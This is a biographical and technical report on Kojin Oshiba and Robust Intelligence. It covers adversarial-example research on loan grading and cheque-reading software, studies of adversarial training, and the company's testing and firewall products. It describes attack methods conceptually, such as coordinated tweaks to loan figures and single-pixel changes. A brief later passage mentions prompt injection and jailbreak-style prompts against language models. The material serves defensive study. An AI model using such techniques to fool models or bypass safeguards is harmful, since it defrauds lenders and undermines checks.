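# Kojin Oshiba: research, company work and public views on AI risk management

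## Oshiba's career, Robust Intelligence and public recognition

Kojin Oshiba (大柴行人, born 1995) is a Japanese computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on the security and reliability of artificial intelligence. In 2019 he and Yaron Singer, a professor at Harvard, founded Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company whose software tests AI models for faults and screens their inputs and outputs. (A model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a customer's record, into an output, such as a forecast of what the customer will buy.) Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, bought the company in 2024, and Oshiba took an engineering post there. He is also a representative director of the AI Governance Association (AIGA), an industry body in Japan. Before founding the company, he wrote papers with Singer on how easily small changes in data make a model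 produce wrong outputs, and most of his later commentary on AI risk draws on that finding.

### Education and the meeting with Singer

Most of the early dates come from a short profile that the Japanese trade paper Weekly BCN printed with an interview in January 2023. Oshiba entered Harvard in 2014, after Kaisei High School, and at first studied social philosophy. He told the paper that meeting Yusuke Narita, an economist at Yale, convinced him that changing society takes data more than theory. While still a student, he helped set up the Japanese branch of an AI consultancy, which Weekly BCN doesn't name. Robust Intelligence's own page, *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*, identifies the firm as QuantCo and describes Oshiba as a machine learning engineer there and a co-founder of the branch. He graduated in 2019 with a degree in computer science and statistics.

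*A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, by the nonfiction writer Lacy Warner, gives the fullest account of how Oshiba and Singer came to work together. Oshiba, an undergraduate, got special permission to take Singer's graduate seminar and sat in the front row. Singer first noticed him when Oshiba led a workshop on TensorFlow, a free software library for building machine-learning models. They began writing papers together, and Oshiba recalls that Singer treated him as a collaborator rather than simply handing him things to program. Then, at the end of a semester, Singer called him into his office and asked whether he wanted to start a company. Oshiba told Warner that he said yes "before asking any details."

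Sequoia Capital, the first venture capital firm to invest in Robust Intelligence, published Warner's profile on its own website, so the profile is likely to be flattering. It also compresses the timing. *Kojin Oshiba*, an entry in The Org's online directory of company staff, lists him as doing research at Harvard from 2017 to 2019, which leaves room for much more than one semester of joint work. Singer told the Israeli business paper Calcalist that he had known all along that he and Oshiba would eventually start a company.

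In Warner's account, the question of what the company should do came after the initial agreement. Oshiba gives a slightly different order of events. In Weekly BCN, he describes long discussions with Singer about the weaknesses of AI, which convinced him that research alone was not enough and that somebody had to put the results to use in society. He had planned to become a researcher but changed course just before graduating. The two accounts are compatible, since Oshiba could have been sure of the problem and of his partner without yet having a product in mind.

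Singer had run into the problem as a doctoral student at Berkeley, where he started a small advertising company, BIDWAVE, and found that his algorithm kept returning wrong answers. He explains the reason using Google Maps as an example. One part of such a system predicts how long each street will take to drive, and another part searches for the fastest route, treating those predictions as facts. If the system predicts 20 minutes for one route and 22 for another, but the first actually takes 25, it will send the driver the slower way even though the search works perfectly. Oshiba applied the idea to AI in general, telling Warner that "identifying limitations in algorithms is identifying limitations in AI".

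Sources differ on how many founders Robust Intelligence had, but two is the best-supported number. The company names Singer and Oshiba, as does *Robust Intelligence* by Cisco Investments, Cisco's venture arm. Employbl's *Robust Intelligence*, a page on a jobs site, adds Eric Balkanski and Alexander Rilee. A jobs site is weak evidence against the company's own account, though the listing may reflect an early role for Balkanski and Rilee. The journalist Sophie Shulman (2021), in *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global*, credits only Singer.

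### Investors, staff and the first customer

Warner writes that in late 2019 Singer offered the bank JPMorgan Chase a pilot that exposed weaknesses in its predictive models. The bank declined because one of its engineers saw no present need for such a product. Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner and former vice-president of engineering at Google, did see a need. He became the first investor and introduced Singer to the bank's head of AI and quantum security. In February 2020, a month before the pandemic arrived, the security head promised to find a budget within six months.

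Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after an unsolicited message on LinkedIn. Expedia bought an "AI firewall", Robust Intelligence's name for software that checks a model's inputs and outputs in use and blocks problematic ones. At that point the product was only a mock-up made in a design program. "Shit, now we have to make this work," Oshiba remembers thinking. Three months before delivery was due, seven of the twelve employees resigned, discouraged by having a single customer after a year and a half. Singer and Oshiba met at a picnic table near the office to decide whether to return the investors' money. They chose to go on, and delivered on time with a staff of five. These details are among the more believable parts of the profile, which appears on an investor's website, because an investor trying to make its company look good would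 not invent them.

They do not fit easily with the press report on the company's public launch. Global Venturing's *Robust Intelligence grasps $14m* lists 15 employees and ten clients, though some of those clients may only have been trying the software.

Shulman reports that Sequoia led Robust Intelligence's $3 million seed round before the pandemic and its $11 million Series A (the first large round after seed money) in March 2020, and that Tiger Global and Sequoia led its $30 million Series B in December 2021. Global Venturing adds that Engineering Capital and Harpoon Ventures took part in the first two rounds. The company's recruitment page, *Join us on our mission to pioneer AI application security*, also lists In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves the American intelligence agencies, as a backer of the Series B.

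Those three rounds come to $44 million, the only part of the total that can be traced round by round. The biographies of Oshiba give $60 million, as does Yasukazu Hirata (2025) in *AIガバナンス、倫理、セキュリティ*, a set of slides by the Cisco employee who had built up Robust Intelligence's business in Japan. Cisco may have supplied part of the $16 million difference. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024), Cisco's venture arm had invested a couple of years before the purchase. Robust Intelligence does not list Cisco among its Series B investors, so that money probably came separately. The $60 million figure is therefore plausible, but it comes from people close to the company and from biographies that share much of their wording.

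### The sale to Cisco and Oshiba's post there

Cisco announced in late August 2024 that it intended to buy Robust Intelligence. Biographies of Oshiba disagree about when the sale took place. Gold House's *Kojin Oshiba* gives September 2024, while *SVJP Welcomes Kojin Oshiba as new Executive Committee Member*, a notice from the business network Silicon Valley Japan Platform, gives October in an otherwise almost identical text. Cisco's own page introducing Robust Intelligence as part of the company also gives October. However, an update at the top of Cisco's original announcement, *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024), reports the acquisition as complete on 24 September 2024. This report uses that date because the update was written at the time, while the other sources gave the month later.

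The price is less certain. Warner puts it at $400 million and writes that Singer accepted the bid in the summer of 2024 after three other offers. Cisco gave no figure when it announced the deal, and SiliconANGLE reported the price as undisclosed. As an early shareholder, Sequoia was in a position to know the price, but it also had an incentive to let a high figure become public. Both biographies describe the sale as if Oshiba made it alone, but Singer was the chief executive and, by Warner's account, accepted the offer.

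The same two biographies state that Oshiba "now leads its AI organization", meaning Cisco's, which probably overstates his role. Hiroaki Sakuma (2025), in *AIガバナンスをめぐる経営‧実務の現状と課題*, slides on how Japanese companies govern their AI, gives Oshiba's title in December 2025 as Director of AI Engineering. Sakuma runs AIGA's secretariat and once worked at Robust Intelligence, so he is unlikely to have the title wrong. The Org lists Oshiba as Director of Engineering, AI, since September 2024. Directors usually rank below vice-presidents, and Constellation Research's *Yaron Singer* gives Singer's title as Vice President of Engineering for AI at Cisco. Cisco's job advertisement *Chief of Staff, Robust Intelligence* may show where the biographies' wording came from, since it describes the whole Robust Intelligence team as having joined "to lead research and development of security and AI". Oshiba leads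 engineers within that effort, and nothing in these sources puts all of Cisco's AI work under him.

Oshiba was a director until at least the end of 2025, but it is less clear whether he still held the post in 2026. On 14 January 2026, the Japanese business school group GLOBIS posted a panel discussion with him, *AI共創時代の生存戦略* (2026), which billed him as co-founder of Robust Intelligence and did not mention Cisco. Speakers often choose the billing that audiences will recognise, so the omission is not evidence that he had left.

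### Lists and profiles

Oshiba has been on the Forbes 30 Under 30 lists for North America and for Japan, according to biographies from Gold House and the Silicon Valley Japan Platform. Neither biography gives a year for either listing, but the possible range for the Japanese one is 2018 to 2025. Forbes JAPAN has run its list since 2018, according to Keio University's *SFC Student Selected for Forbes JAPAN 30 UNDER 30 2023* (2023), and Oshiba, born in 1995, turned thirty in 2025.

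Keio says the lists are meant to highlight talented young people who will lead the next generation. Editors therefore choose people for their promise, which for a company founder largely means business promise, such as money raised, known customers and a growing market. They do not examine whether the founder's opinions about AI risk are correct, so a place on a list is not evidence for or against those opinions.

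The Gold House page is even weaker evidence of recognition. Gold House is an American organisation that promotes people of Asian and Pacific descent in business and the arts. Its entry on Oshiba is a five-sentence biography that mentions no prize from Gold House itself, so it shows only that the organisation thought him worth presenting to its public. Some honours went to Robust Intelligence and should not be credited to Oshiba personally. Weekly BCN reports that CB Insights, a firm that tracks young companies, listed the company among the hundred most promising AI start-ups two years in a row, and Cisco says that the research firm Gartner named it a "Cool Vendor" for AI security.

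### Governance, validation, robustness and adversarial examples

Oshiba's views have to be judged from his research and public arguments, which both rely on a small technical vocabulary. To illustrate it, suppose a supermarket chain installs cameras at its self-service tills, with a model that recognises fruit and vegetables and charges for them.

AI governance is the set of rules, responsibilities and checks by which an organisation directs its use of AI. In the supermarket, it determines who may switch the cameras on, who answers to customers whom the model overcharges, and how many errors would justify switching it off. The University of Tokyo's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2026) stresses that this work involves the whole organisation, from management and the legal department to frontline staff. AIGA's definition, in Sakuma's slides, is more commercial and describes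 governance as the effort to get the most value out of AI by managing its risks properly. Both descriptions assume that the organisation will keep using AI. Sakuma grants that a company that used no AI would have no AI risk, but expects it to fall behind its competitors. Under the first definition above, a supermarket chain that went back to barcodes because of the model's error rates would still be practising AI governance.

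Model validation means testing a machine-learning model, before and during use, for errors, weaknesses and behaviour its owner would not accept. A supermarket chain whose model identifies fruit, for example, might photograph several thousand items, some wet, bruised or half hidden in a bag, and count the mistakes for each kind of fruit. It would repeat the test every few months, because new varieties arrive and cameras get dirty. Oshiba described the security side of this work in an August 2024 interview for Help Net Security's *AI security 2024*. He said a company should first scan a model it has downloaded for malicious code, then look for hidden faults planted in the model or its training data, and then test how the model responds to many kinds of attack. He wants testing to continue for as long as the model is in use, partly because fine-tuning a language model (training it further on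 a company's own material) can break its safeguards even when that material is harmless.

Robustness is how well a model keeps giving right answers when its inputs are altered, by accident or on purpose. If the till recognises 97 of 100 items under good light and 95 when a lamp fails, it is robust to dim light, but it would not be if the number fell to 60. A model is robust to a particular kind and size of change, so calling it robust means little without specifying that change.

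An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, a shopper might put a small patterned sticker on a melon so that the checkout camera identifies it as an onion and the shopper pays the price of an onion. Formally, if *f* is the model, *x* an input and *y* its right answer, an adversarial example is an altered input *x′* that lies within some small distance ε of *x* and still has the right answer *y*, but for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. The distance can be the number of pixels changed or the largest change to any one pixel, and the choice matters a good deal.

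The definition also explains why ordinary testing can miss the problem. If the chain tries a thousand random stickers on the melon and the model gets 999 right, that is an excellent record for accidents. But a thief needs only the one sticker that works, and can search for it. Oshiba told Help Net Security that his research at Harvard had shown that "even minute changes can have huge impacts" on a model's output, at a time when the industry still treated AI as a magic box.

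## Experiments on loan grading and cheque reading

Two studies support Oshiba's remark about minute changes. He co-wrote the first, on loan grading, as a Harvard undergraduate in 2018. The second, also co-written, is on software that reads text from images and came out in 2020, when Robust Intelligence was about a year old. Both are old by the standards of the field. *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation* (Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer, 2019) covers a different subject, how to predict which flight or hotel a person will pick when the appeal of each depends on the other options. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020.

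### Small changes to a loan application

In 2015 LendingClub, an American website, matched borrowers with lenders. It gave every applicant a grade from A to G, which set the interest rate, from 5–8% for an A to 25–29% for a G. Moving up one grade could save a borrower two to five percentage points, so applicants had a reason to misstate their figures slightly.

In *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018), Oshiba, Sarkar, Giebisch and Singer studied how much an applicant would have to shade the facts to change a loan's grade. A note on the paper credits Oshiba, Sarkar and Giebisch with equal contributions. The team had no access to LendingClub's own model, so they trained a neural network to stand in for it, using 421,095 applications from 2015. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple calculations whose settings are adjusted during training. Theirs used 50 facts about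 each applicant, 44 of them numbers such as the credit score and the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income. In testing, it gave the same grade as LendingClub 94.46% of the time.

The team then altered the 44 numbers, and changes averaging 1.3% per figure were enough to make the network wrong on 95% of applications. That count includes both better and worse grades, so it doesn't show how many applicants could have had a cheaper loan. Sarkar and colleagues found that slightly misreporting certain figures can improve an applicant's interest rate, but in the example they illustrate, changes of up to 4% in three figures moved an applicant from A down to B.

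Random errors of 1.3% would affect the grade much less, because some would raise it and others would lower it. An attacker who can see inside the network can work out how each figure affects the grade and change them all so that their effects add up. If each of 44 changes moves the application a thirtieth of the way to the next grade, no single change is enough to alter the grade, but all 44 together are more than enough.

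An ordinary applicant can't see inside the network, so Sarkar and colleagues also designed a cruder attack that didn't require this access. They raised or lowered each figure by a fixed percentage to find the one that most often changed the grade, and then altered only that figure. This was the loan-to-income ratio, which depends on two numbers that applicants supply themselves. For example, an applicant who earns $48,700 and asks for $10,000 has a ratio of 0.205. If she rounds her income up to $50,000, the ratio falls to 0.200. If the network's threshold between B and A, given her other details, is 0.203, this changes her grade from B to A. Altering a second figure as well made the attack considerably stronger.

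Putting a sticker on a melon doesn't change what it is, but raising a loan applicant's income by 1% may change the grade they should receive if they are near a boundary. Sarkar and colleagues assume that changes this small leave the correct grade unchanged. That must be false for some applicants near a boundary, but it is hard to believe that it is false for most of them, since LendingClub's grades would then have depended on rounding errors.

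### Training for the worst case

Sarkar and colleagues tested adversarial training as a remedy, adding altered applications to the training data with their correct grades. They used one kind of alteration at a time and found that a network trained on one kind still failed on others, so an attacker could fool it by switching to another kind.

They therefore borrowed a defence from *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017). Singer co-wrote that paper, but Oshiba did not. The method starts from a list of the kinds of data the model has to handle. Here there were six: unaltered applications, three attacks from the literature, and the one-figure and two-figure versions of the team's own attack. For each kind, the loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, with 0 meaning no error. The goal is to make the largest of the six losses as small as possible,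 even if the average loss is higher.

In the first round, the team trains a network on an equally weighted mixture of all six kinds. They measure its loss on each kind, give more weight to the kinds with the highest losses, and train another network on the new mixture. They repeat this for *T* rounds and average the predictions of all *T* networks. The weight of a kind in any round is proportional to exp(*η* × its total loss so far), where *η* controls how quickly the weights change.

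Suppose one kind has a loss of 0.9 in every round and the other five each have a loss of 0.3. Chen and colleagues' formula gives an *η* of about 0.30 for six kinds and ten rounds. At that value, the hard kind makes up 17% of the mixture in the first round, 19% in the second and about half by the tenth. In practice, its loss would fall as its share grew, and the weight would then shift towards whichever kind now had the highest loss.

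Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee for the averaged model. If *m* is the number of kinds, then

worst loss ≤ *α* × (best achievable worst loss) + √(2 log(*m*)/*T*)

The number *α* describes how good the training is in each round. If *α* is 1, every round finds the best possible network for its mixture, and if *α* is 1.2, every round comes within 20% of the lowest possible loss.

The proof treats training as a game between a learner, who picks a network, and an adversary, who picks the weights. Because the adversary keeps moving weight towards the kinds with the highest losses, its average result over all the rounds falls short of what it would have got by putting all its weight on the worst kind from the start by at most the square-root term. The learner's loss in each round is at most *α* times the best achievable worst loss, since a weighted average of six losses cannot exceed the largest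 of them. Together, these two facts give the bound. Averaging the networks' predictions does not weaken it as long as the loss is convex in them, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Most standard losses are convex.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it also requires every loss to lie between 0 and 1. With six kinds and ten rounds, the added term is √(2 × 1.79/10), or about 0.60. Keeping the worst loss within 0.60 of a multiple of the best rules out very little when no loss can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.06 takes 1,000 rounds, and therefore 1,000 networks. Chen and colleagues also assume that training a neural network achieves a particular *α*, which nobody has proved.

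The case for the method therefore has to rest on its results. Sarkar and colleagues ran ten rounds, and the worst of the six losses fell from 1.0 to 0.6. Accuracy on the worst kind of application rose from 50% to 70%, so the model still misgraded three in ten of them. They describe the 20 points as a gain over a benchmark that kept the six weights equal throughout, which suggests that the reweighting itself helped, beyond the effect of showing the network altered data.

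### One pixel, and two readers of a cheque

An attacker has fewer ways to alter a black-and-white image than a colour photograph, because each pixel is either black or white and can't be darkened slightly to hide a change. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) asked whether this made software that reads such images safer. All six researchers, including Oshiba and Singer, listed Robust Intelligence as an affiliation. Their names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who did what. The six include Balkanski and Rilee, the two extra founders on Employbl's page, so both had at least an early role in the company.

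The team changed small numbers of pixels and observed how the software's answers changed. One target was Tesseract, a free, Google-sponsored program that reads printed text. They tested 100 four-letter words that Tesseract read correctly, and changing a single pixel made it read about half of them as different English words. The team sensibly excluded nonsense results, since a spelling check would catch those but not a wrong word that exists. The Tesseract result supports Oshiba's remark to Help Net Security more directly than anything else in his published research.

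The cheque-reading software was much harder to attack. The team licensed it from companies that supply most of the major American banks, and got it to misread 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. In about three-quarters of these misreadings, the software rated the wrong amount at least 50% likely in both places where a cheque states its amount.

Cheque-reading software is hard to fool mainly because a cheque gives its amount twice, in figures and in words, and the software reads each with a separate model. If the two models disagree, the software flags the cheque, so an attacker has to fool both into reading the same wrong amount. A mistake that is easy to cause in one form may be unlikely in the other, since a 1 looks much like a 7 but the word "one" doesn't look like "seven".

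The attack's 17.1% success rate is encouraging as a measure of the two-reader design, because a simple cross-check that banks were using long before anybody wrote about adversarial examples stopped about five attempts in six. It is less encouraging as a measure of risk, because a thief can try more than once. Balkanski and colleagues point out that cheque fraud cost American banks $1.3 billion in 2018, though nothing links that sum to altered pixels. With only 111 cheques in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 25%, even if those cheques were typical. The test also covered only the reading software, and banks have other defences, such as limits on deposits.

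### Real systems and changes an applicant can make

The cheque study tested software that banks used, whereas the loan study tested a network that imitated LendingClub's grading. The network agreed with LendingClub on 94% of ordinary applications, but it could still have placed the boundaries between grades differently, and attacks succeed at those boundaries. The 95% result may therefore not hold for LendingClub's own system. Many of the 44 figures the network used were also beyond an applicant's control, since applicants cannot choose to raise their credit score by 1.3%, for example. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledged this problem and asked for more research on which changes are feasible.

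*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, tested a real model that had handled more than 400,000 overdraft requests at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. A standard attack changed the model's decision in 75% of cases, but its true success rate was zero because every altered request broke some rule of the bank's data, such as a debt ratio that did not match the customer's debts and income. The team then wrote an attack that followed the rules and changed only the 16 of 46 figures that an outsider could influence. It succeeded on 8.45% of real overdrafts. After they retrained the model on the successful examples, the same attack stopped working.

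That is far below 95%. Part of the gap may be because the model was a vote among 500 decision trees rather than a neural network, but the result suggests that the danger is smaller than it appears in studies where an attacker can change anything.

Results from LendingClub's data, however, suggest the opposite. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used the data to train a network that predicts which borrowers will default, a task related to grading but distinct from it. They first ran an unrestricted attack and then discarded impossible records, such as those with a monthly instalment that did not follow from the loan's size, rate and length. An average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. They then made the attack follow the instalment formula at every step and change only things a borrower controls, such as the stated income and the purpose of the loan. This version produced an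 average of 2,832.3 valid successes. With or without the restrictions, the attack lowered the network's score for picking out defaulters from 0.308 to 0.105, on a scale where 1 is perfect and ranking borrowers at random would score about 0.20.

Discarding the impossible records had thus measured how clumsy the attack was and revealed little about how safe the model was. The restrictions do matter for a set of online card payments, where Zeng and colleagues found that limiting the attacker to fields a fraudster could reach cut the valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. Their effect depends on whether a model relies on facts that the applicant supplies. LendingClub's data contain many of those, so the objection that applicants could not make the changes is weaker against the 2018 study than it first appears, though it still counts against the exact figure of 95%.

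Applicants have even more control over their wording than over their figures. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, found that small, neutral wording changes in a loan description could substantially change a model's estimate of the risk. They also found that adversarial training reduced the problem without making the model less accurate.

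### When the test matches the training

Sarkar and colleagues tested their improved model on the same five alterations they had trained it on. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, University of Twente, September 2026) shows how much this matters. The team took 396,030 LendingClub loans and trained models to predict which borrowers would repay. The attacks could alter only six facts that an applicant might plausibly manipulate, including income and postcode. For each kind of attack, the team trained a model on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% altered data, then tested it against every kind.

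Each score below is the chance that their neural network ranks a borrower who repaid above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The gradient attack uses the network's inner workings to shift every input value by a fixed amount, while the minimal attack looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. Random corruption replaces some values with extreme ones.

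| Training data | No attack | Gradient attack | Minimal attack | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| With gradient attack | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
| With random corruption | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| With a mixture of attacks | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

Training on the gradient attack helps a great deal against that attack but not at all against random corruption, and the reverse is true of training on random corruption. Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Prosper, another lending site.

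The 0.952 is suspicious because an ordinary network scores only 0.901 when it is not under attack, and an attack should not make the task easier. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the gradient attack moves figures by a fixed amount, and that the network learns to recognise the shift. Their detailed results support this. The network trained on the gradient attack caught 68.4% of defaulters whose figures were unaltered and 84.7% of those whose figures the attack had altered, while its results for good borrowers were the same in both tests. A real applicant who rounds up an income would not produce this fixed shift. FraudBench has a similar result, possibly for the same reason. After adversarial training, the LendingClub network scored 0.316 under attack, slightly more than the ordinary network scored without one.

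The same doubt applies to the 2018 result. The rise from 50% to 70% was measured against five alterations the model had already seen, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers only the kinds of data on the list, so neither gives any assurance about a sixth attack.

The idea of training against several attacks at once has found more support. Sarkar and colleagues judged their models by their worst score on any test. By that measure, training on the mixture raises the score of the Twente neural network from 0.855 to 0.867 and that of a transformer, a newer type of network, from 0.856 to 0.875. It slightly lowers the score of logistic regression, the simplest of the three models and the closest to a traditional credit score, from 0.861 to 0.858. The gains are far smaller than 20 points, partly because attacks confined to six facts had done less damage to begin with.

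## From defending against attackers to testing for a company's own mistakes

The loan and cheque studies both concern attackers who deliberately alter a model's input, and Robust Intelligence set out to sell protection against such attackers. Oshiba told Weekly BCN in January 2023 that around 2018 people had pictured AI as an all-powerful "magic box" (魔法の箱), while his research kept finding risks in it. He and Singer saw a need for security against outside threats, but an early customer asked for a way to monitor for problems inside the company as well. The founders learned that executives feared carelessness by their own engineers and data scientists more than any attack. The company therefore moved to AI risk management over a model's whole life, including development. It built one platform for most common kinds of model, including image and language models.

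The newspaper paraphrases Oshiba almost throughout, so the wording may be the interviewer's. The story fits Warner's account of the first sale, in which Expedia's vice-president of data science wanted the product for quality assurance, perhaps even more than for security. He employed many people with doctorates who were excellent researchers but weak programmers, and he hoped the software would find faults in the models they were building. Those models predicted whether a customer would buy a room or flight at a given price, and such a model can lose money even if nobody attacks it. But both accounts probably come from the founders, so they don't independently confirm each other.

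Weekly BCN gives no date for the change, but a two-part podcast interview with Oshiba suggests that it came early. The first part's entry on Podchaser, a podcast directory, describes Robust Intelligence as a $14 million start-up, which places the recording before the December 2021 funding round. The topics listed for that part include the operational risks of AI, and those for the second are security, fairness and interpretability (how well people can understand why a model gave its answer). The entries do not give Oshiba's opinions on these topics.

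### The argument for watching a model's whole life

According to Warner, the founders began with three axioms: AI would grow exponentially, nobody could expand it responsibly without a way to secure it, and AI security would therefore become a market worth billions of dollars. The dangers described in the Weekly BCN interview also include a company's own mistakes. These can enter with the data, during training or months after release, so a single inspection before launch will not catch them all.

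The argument also assumes, though neither founder states this explicitly, that outsiders can write software that works on almost any model and finds faults a company's own engineers have missed. This is plausible for faults that look much the same everywhere, such as empty fields or mismatched units, but less so for faults that depend on the business, because a general-purpose test doesn't include information such as which borrowers deserve credit.

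Oshiba's research supports the change of direction less than one might expect. The small changes in the loan study caused damage because an attacker had coordinated them, and an engineer's mistakes aren't coordinated that way. But those mistakes can be larger, since one wrong setting can change the same field in every record by a large factor.

### A loan application in the wrong format

Suppose a lender's model expects annual income, and the applicant who earns $48,700 a year again asks for $10,000, a loan-to-income ratio of 0.205. Then an engineer updates the application form, and it starts sending monthly income instead. The model now receives $4,058 and a ratio of 2.46. It gives a creditworthy applicant a terrible grade, and does the same to nearly everybody else, without crashing or showing an error message. Engineers call this a silent failure. Singer discussed silent failures on a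 podcast that Robust Intelligence promoted in *how to build robust ai systems with towards data science*.

The company's product offered three chances to catch such a fault. The first was automated testing before release. For the loan model, a tester would introduce known errors into ordinary applications, such as a blank income, text in place of a number, or a monthly figure in place of an annual one, and count how often the grade changed. If the model accepted a monthly income without flagging it, the engineers could add a check on the units before the problem affected any customer.

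The second was to monitor the model in use. Software can compare each day's applications with the model's training data. If the average income falls overnight from $75,000 to $6,250, somebody should get an alert, even though every figure is a valid number.

The third, the AI firewall, worked on one case at a time. It could stop the application with a ratio of 2.46 before the grade reached the lender's staff, because hardly any loan in the training data had a ratio near that.

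Each of these checks can miss errors. If only one partner website sends monthly figures, and it supplies 3% of applications, the average income falls by less than 3%, which looks like normal weekly variation. The firewall may also miss an applicant who earns $600,000 a year, because the monthly figure of $50,000 looks like a normal annual salary. To catch that error, someone must have planned to compare the form with another record, such as a tax return.

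### Singer's three classes of risk and four steps

Singer, rather than Oshiba, presented the company's fullest public classification of these problems, in a keynote in Tokyo in December 2023. According to Robust Intelligence's summary, he divided AI risk into operational, ethical and security risk. In the lender's case, the wrong income format is an operational risk. A model that turns down women more often than men with the same finances would be an ethical risk, and an applicant who slightly misstates her income to get a better grade exploits a security weakness.

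The same weakness can belong to more than one class. A model that relies too heavily on stated income, for example, can fail because an engineer is careless or because an applicant lies. The scheme is more useful for deciding who in a company should deal with a problem than for finding its cause.

Singer recommended four steps:

- **Policy:** identify the weaknesses of the company's AI, consider how to control them and write the result into internal rules.
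- **Testing:** automate the checks, and run them during both development and use.
- **Protection:** put an AI firewall around the model once it is in use.
- **Reporting:** automate reports of the risks found, to save money and keep departments in touch with one another.

Policy has to come before testing, because a test needs a standard. A lender can measure how often its model changes a grade after a 1% change in income, but its managers must decide whether 2% of applications is too many. The other three steps depend on how good that decision is.

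### Generative AI and the return of the attacker

The product soon had to change again. In January 2023 a large consulting firm, close to signing a contract worth at least a million dollars, told Singer that its chief executive had come back from Davos doubting whether Robust Intelligence was still relevant. Everybody there had been talking about large language models, which generate text, while the company's product was for predictive models. Other customers paused their spending. Warner writes that Singer proposed giving Oshiba and a team of two engineers six weeks to build a working firewall for generative AI. New versions were to follow every six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on the project. This is the clearest case in the sources of Oshiba personally leading a product.

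That September Oshiba spoke to the Silicon Valley Japan Platform (SVJP) about both AI faults and misuse. SVJP's *Constraining AI Risks* separates problems in the models themselves, such as confident false statements, from harmful uses, such as faked images of real people. Oshiba said his company detects anomalies, finds out why they happen and decides on a remedy, with the most emphasis on the remedy. This method suits the first kind of problem much better, because a firewall around a bank's chatbot can't stop a stranger from making fake images with other software.

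By August 2024, when he spoke to Help Net Security, Oshiba was again focusing on attackers. He compared the state of AI security to the early years of cybersecurity, with development well ahead of protection, and expected attacks to grow in number and skill as more companies adopted AI. In an undated interview that Robust Intelligence posted as its *PYMNTS AI Effect Interview*, he described phishing and data theft as "very classic cybersecurity threats" that were reappearing in a new form because companies were building AI applications for internal use.

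The return makes technical sense because attacking a language model requires far less skill than attacking the loan network. To fool the loan network, an attacker had to work out which numbers to alter and by how much. A language model accepts ordinary sentences, so an attacker can try to write a prompt that gets it to break its rules, or hide an instruction in a document it will process.

Honest mistakes by a company's own engineers remained part of the problem, and attackers could sometimes exploit them. Warner reports that a pilot with the generative product's first paying customer, a Fortune 100 company, exposed major weaknesses. The pilot also showed the team that businesses often fine-tuned existing models to make them cheaper and more accurate, which created new security risks.

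The meaning of "AI firewall" changed as the market did. On an early page about its mission, Robust Intelligence described software that learns the weaknesses of one model and wraps around it to keep it from making mistakes. NVIDIA's *Robust Intelligence CEO Yaron Singer on the AI Podcast* similarly describes the firewall as constantly stress-testing a company's models. In 2024, Oshiba instead told Help Net Security that a firewall should be "model-agnostic", so that it can wrap around any model, and should draw on the latest threat intelligence. He compared it to a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website.

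Oshiba said that companies now got their generative models almost entirely from outside suppliers, which helps explain the change. A firm that rents a model may be unable to inspect it and may replace it next year, so it wants a filter that will also work with the next model. But a general filter is less tailored to the particular ways one model goes wrong, and that tailoring was the original selling point.

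Oshiba said that American law did not yet protect people comprehensively against AI risk. He thought it quite possible that Congress would vote on AI safety bills. He rated President Biden's executive order on AI among the more effective attempts at regulation, though it covered only the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Weighing the word of a company that sells tests

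Robust Intelligence stood to gain from persuading companies that untested models were dangerous. It sold products for two of Singer's four steps, testing and protection, and in their third axiom the founders were forecasting their own market. The diagnosis could still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the company.

SVJP's notice for the 2023 talk names JPMorgan Chase, the US Department of Defense, Deloitte, Tokio Marine and NEC among organisations that trust the company. The names appear in a speaker biography, which speakers normally provide themselves. Weekly BCN writes that large companies around the world took up the platform within a short time, but Warner describes staff resigning over the lack of customers. Even an accurate customer list would show only who paid, not how many faults the software found or missed.

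Praise from users can have the same weakness. In an article from Hitachi, its subsidiary Hitachi Solutions says it used the company's "AI Testing" and "AI Firewall" internally, decided it could recommend them, and signed a contract to resell them. Internal use is better evidence than a logo on a web page, but the article was sponsored, and a reseller profits from every sale.

Testing has a more fundamental limit, which would remain even if the seller were disinterested. If a model handles 3,000 test applications without a mistake, standard statistical methods give 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%, but only for applications like those in the test. The result doesn't show how the model would perform if the form started sending monthly incomes, unless the test included them. The same limit appeared in the studies of adversarial training.

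The natural reply is that companies will use these models anyway, and that untested use is worse. A lender that tests for twenty known faults may still miss a twenty-first, but without any tests it can miss all of them. If two lenders use the same model for the same decisions, the one that doesn't test it is surely taking the greater risk.

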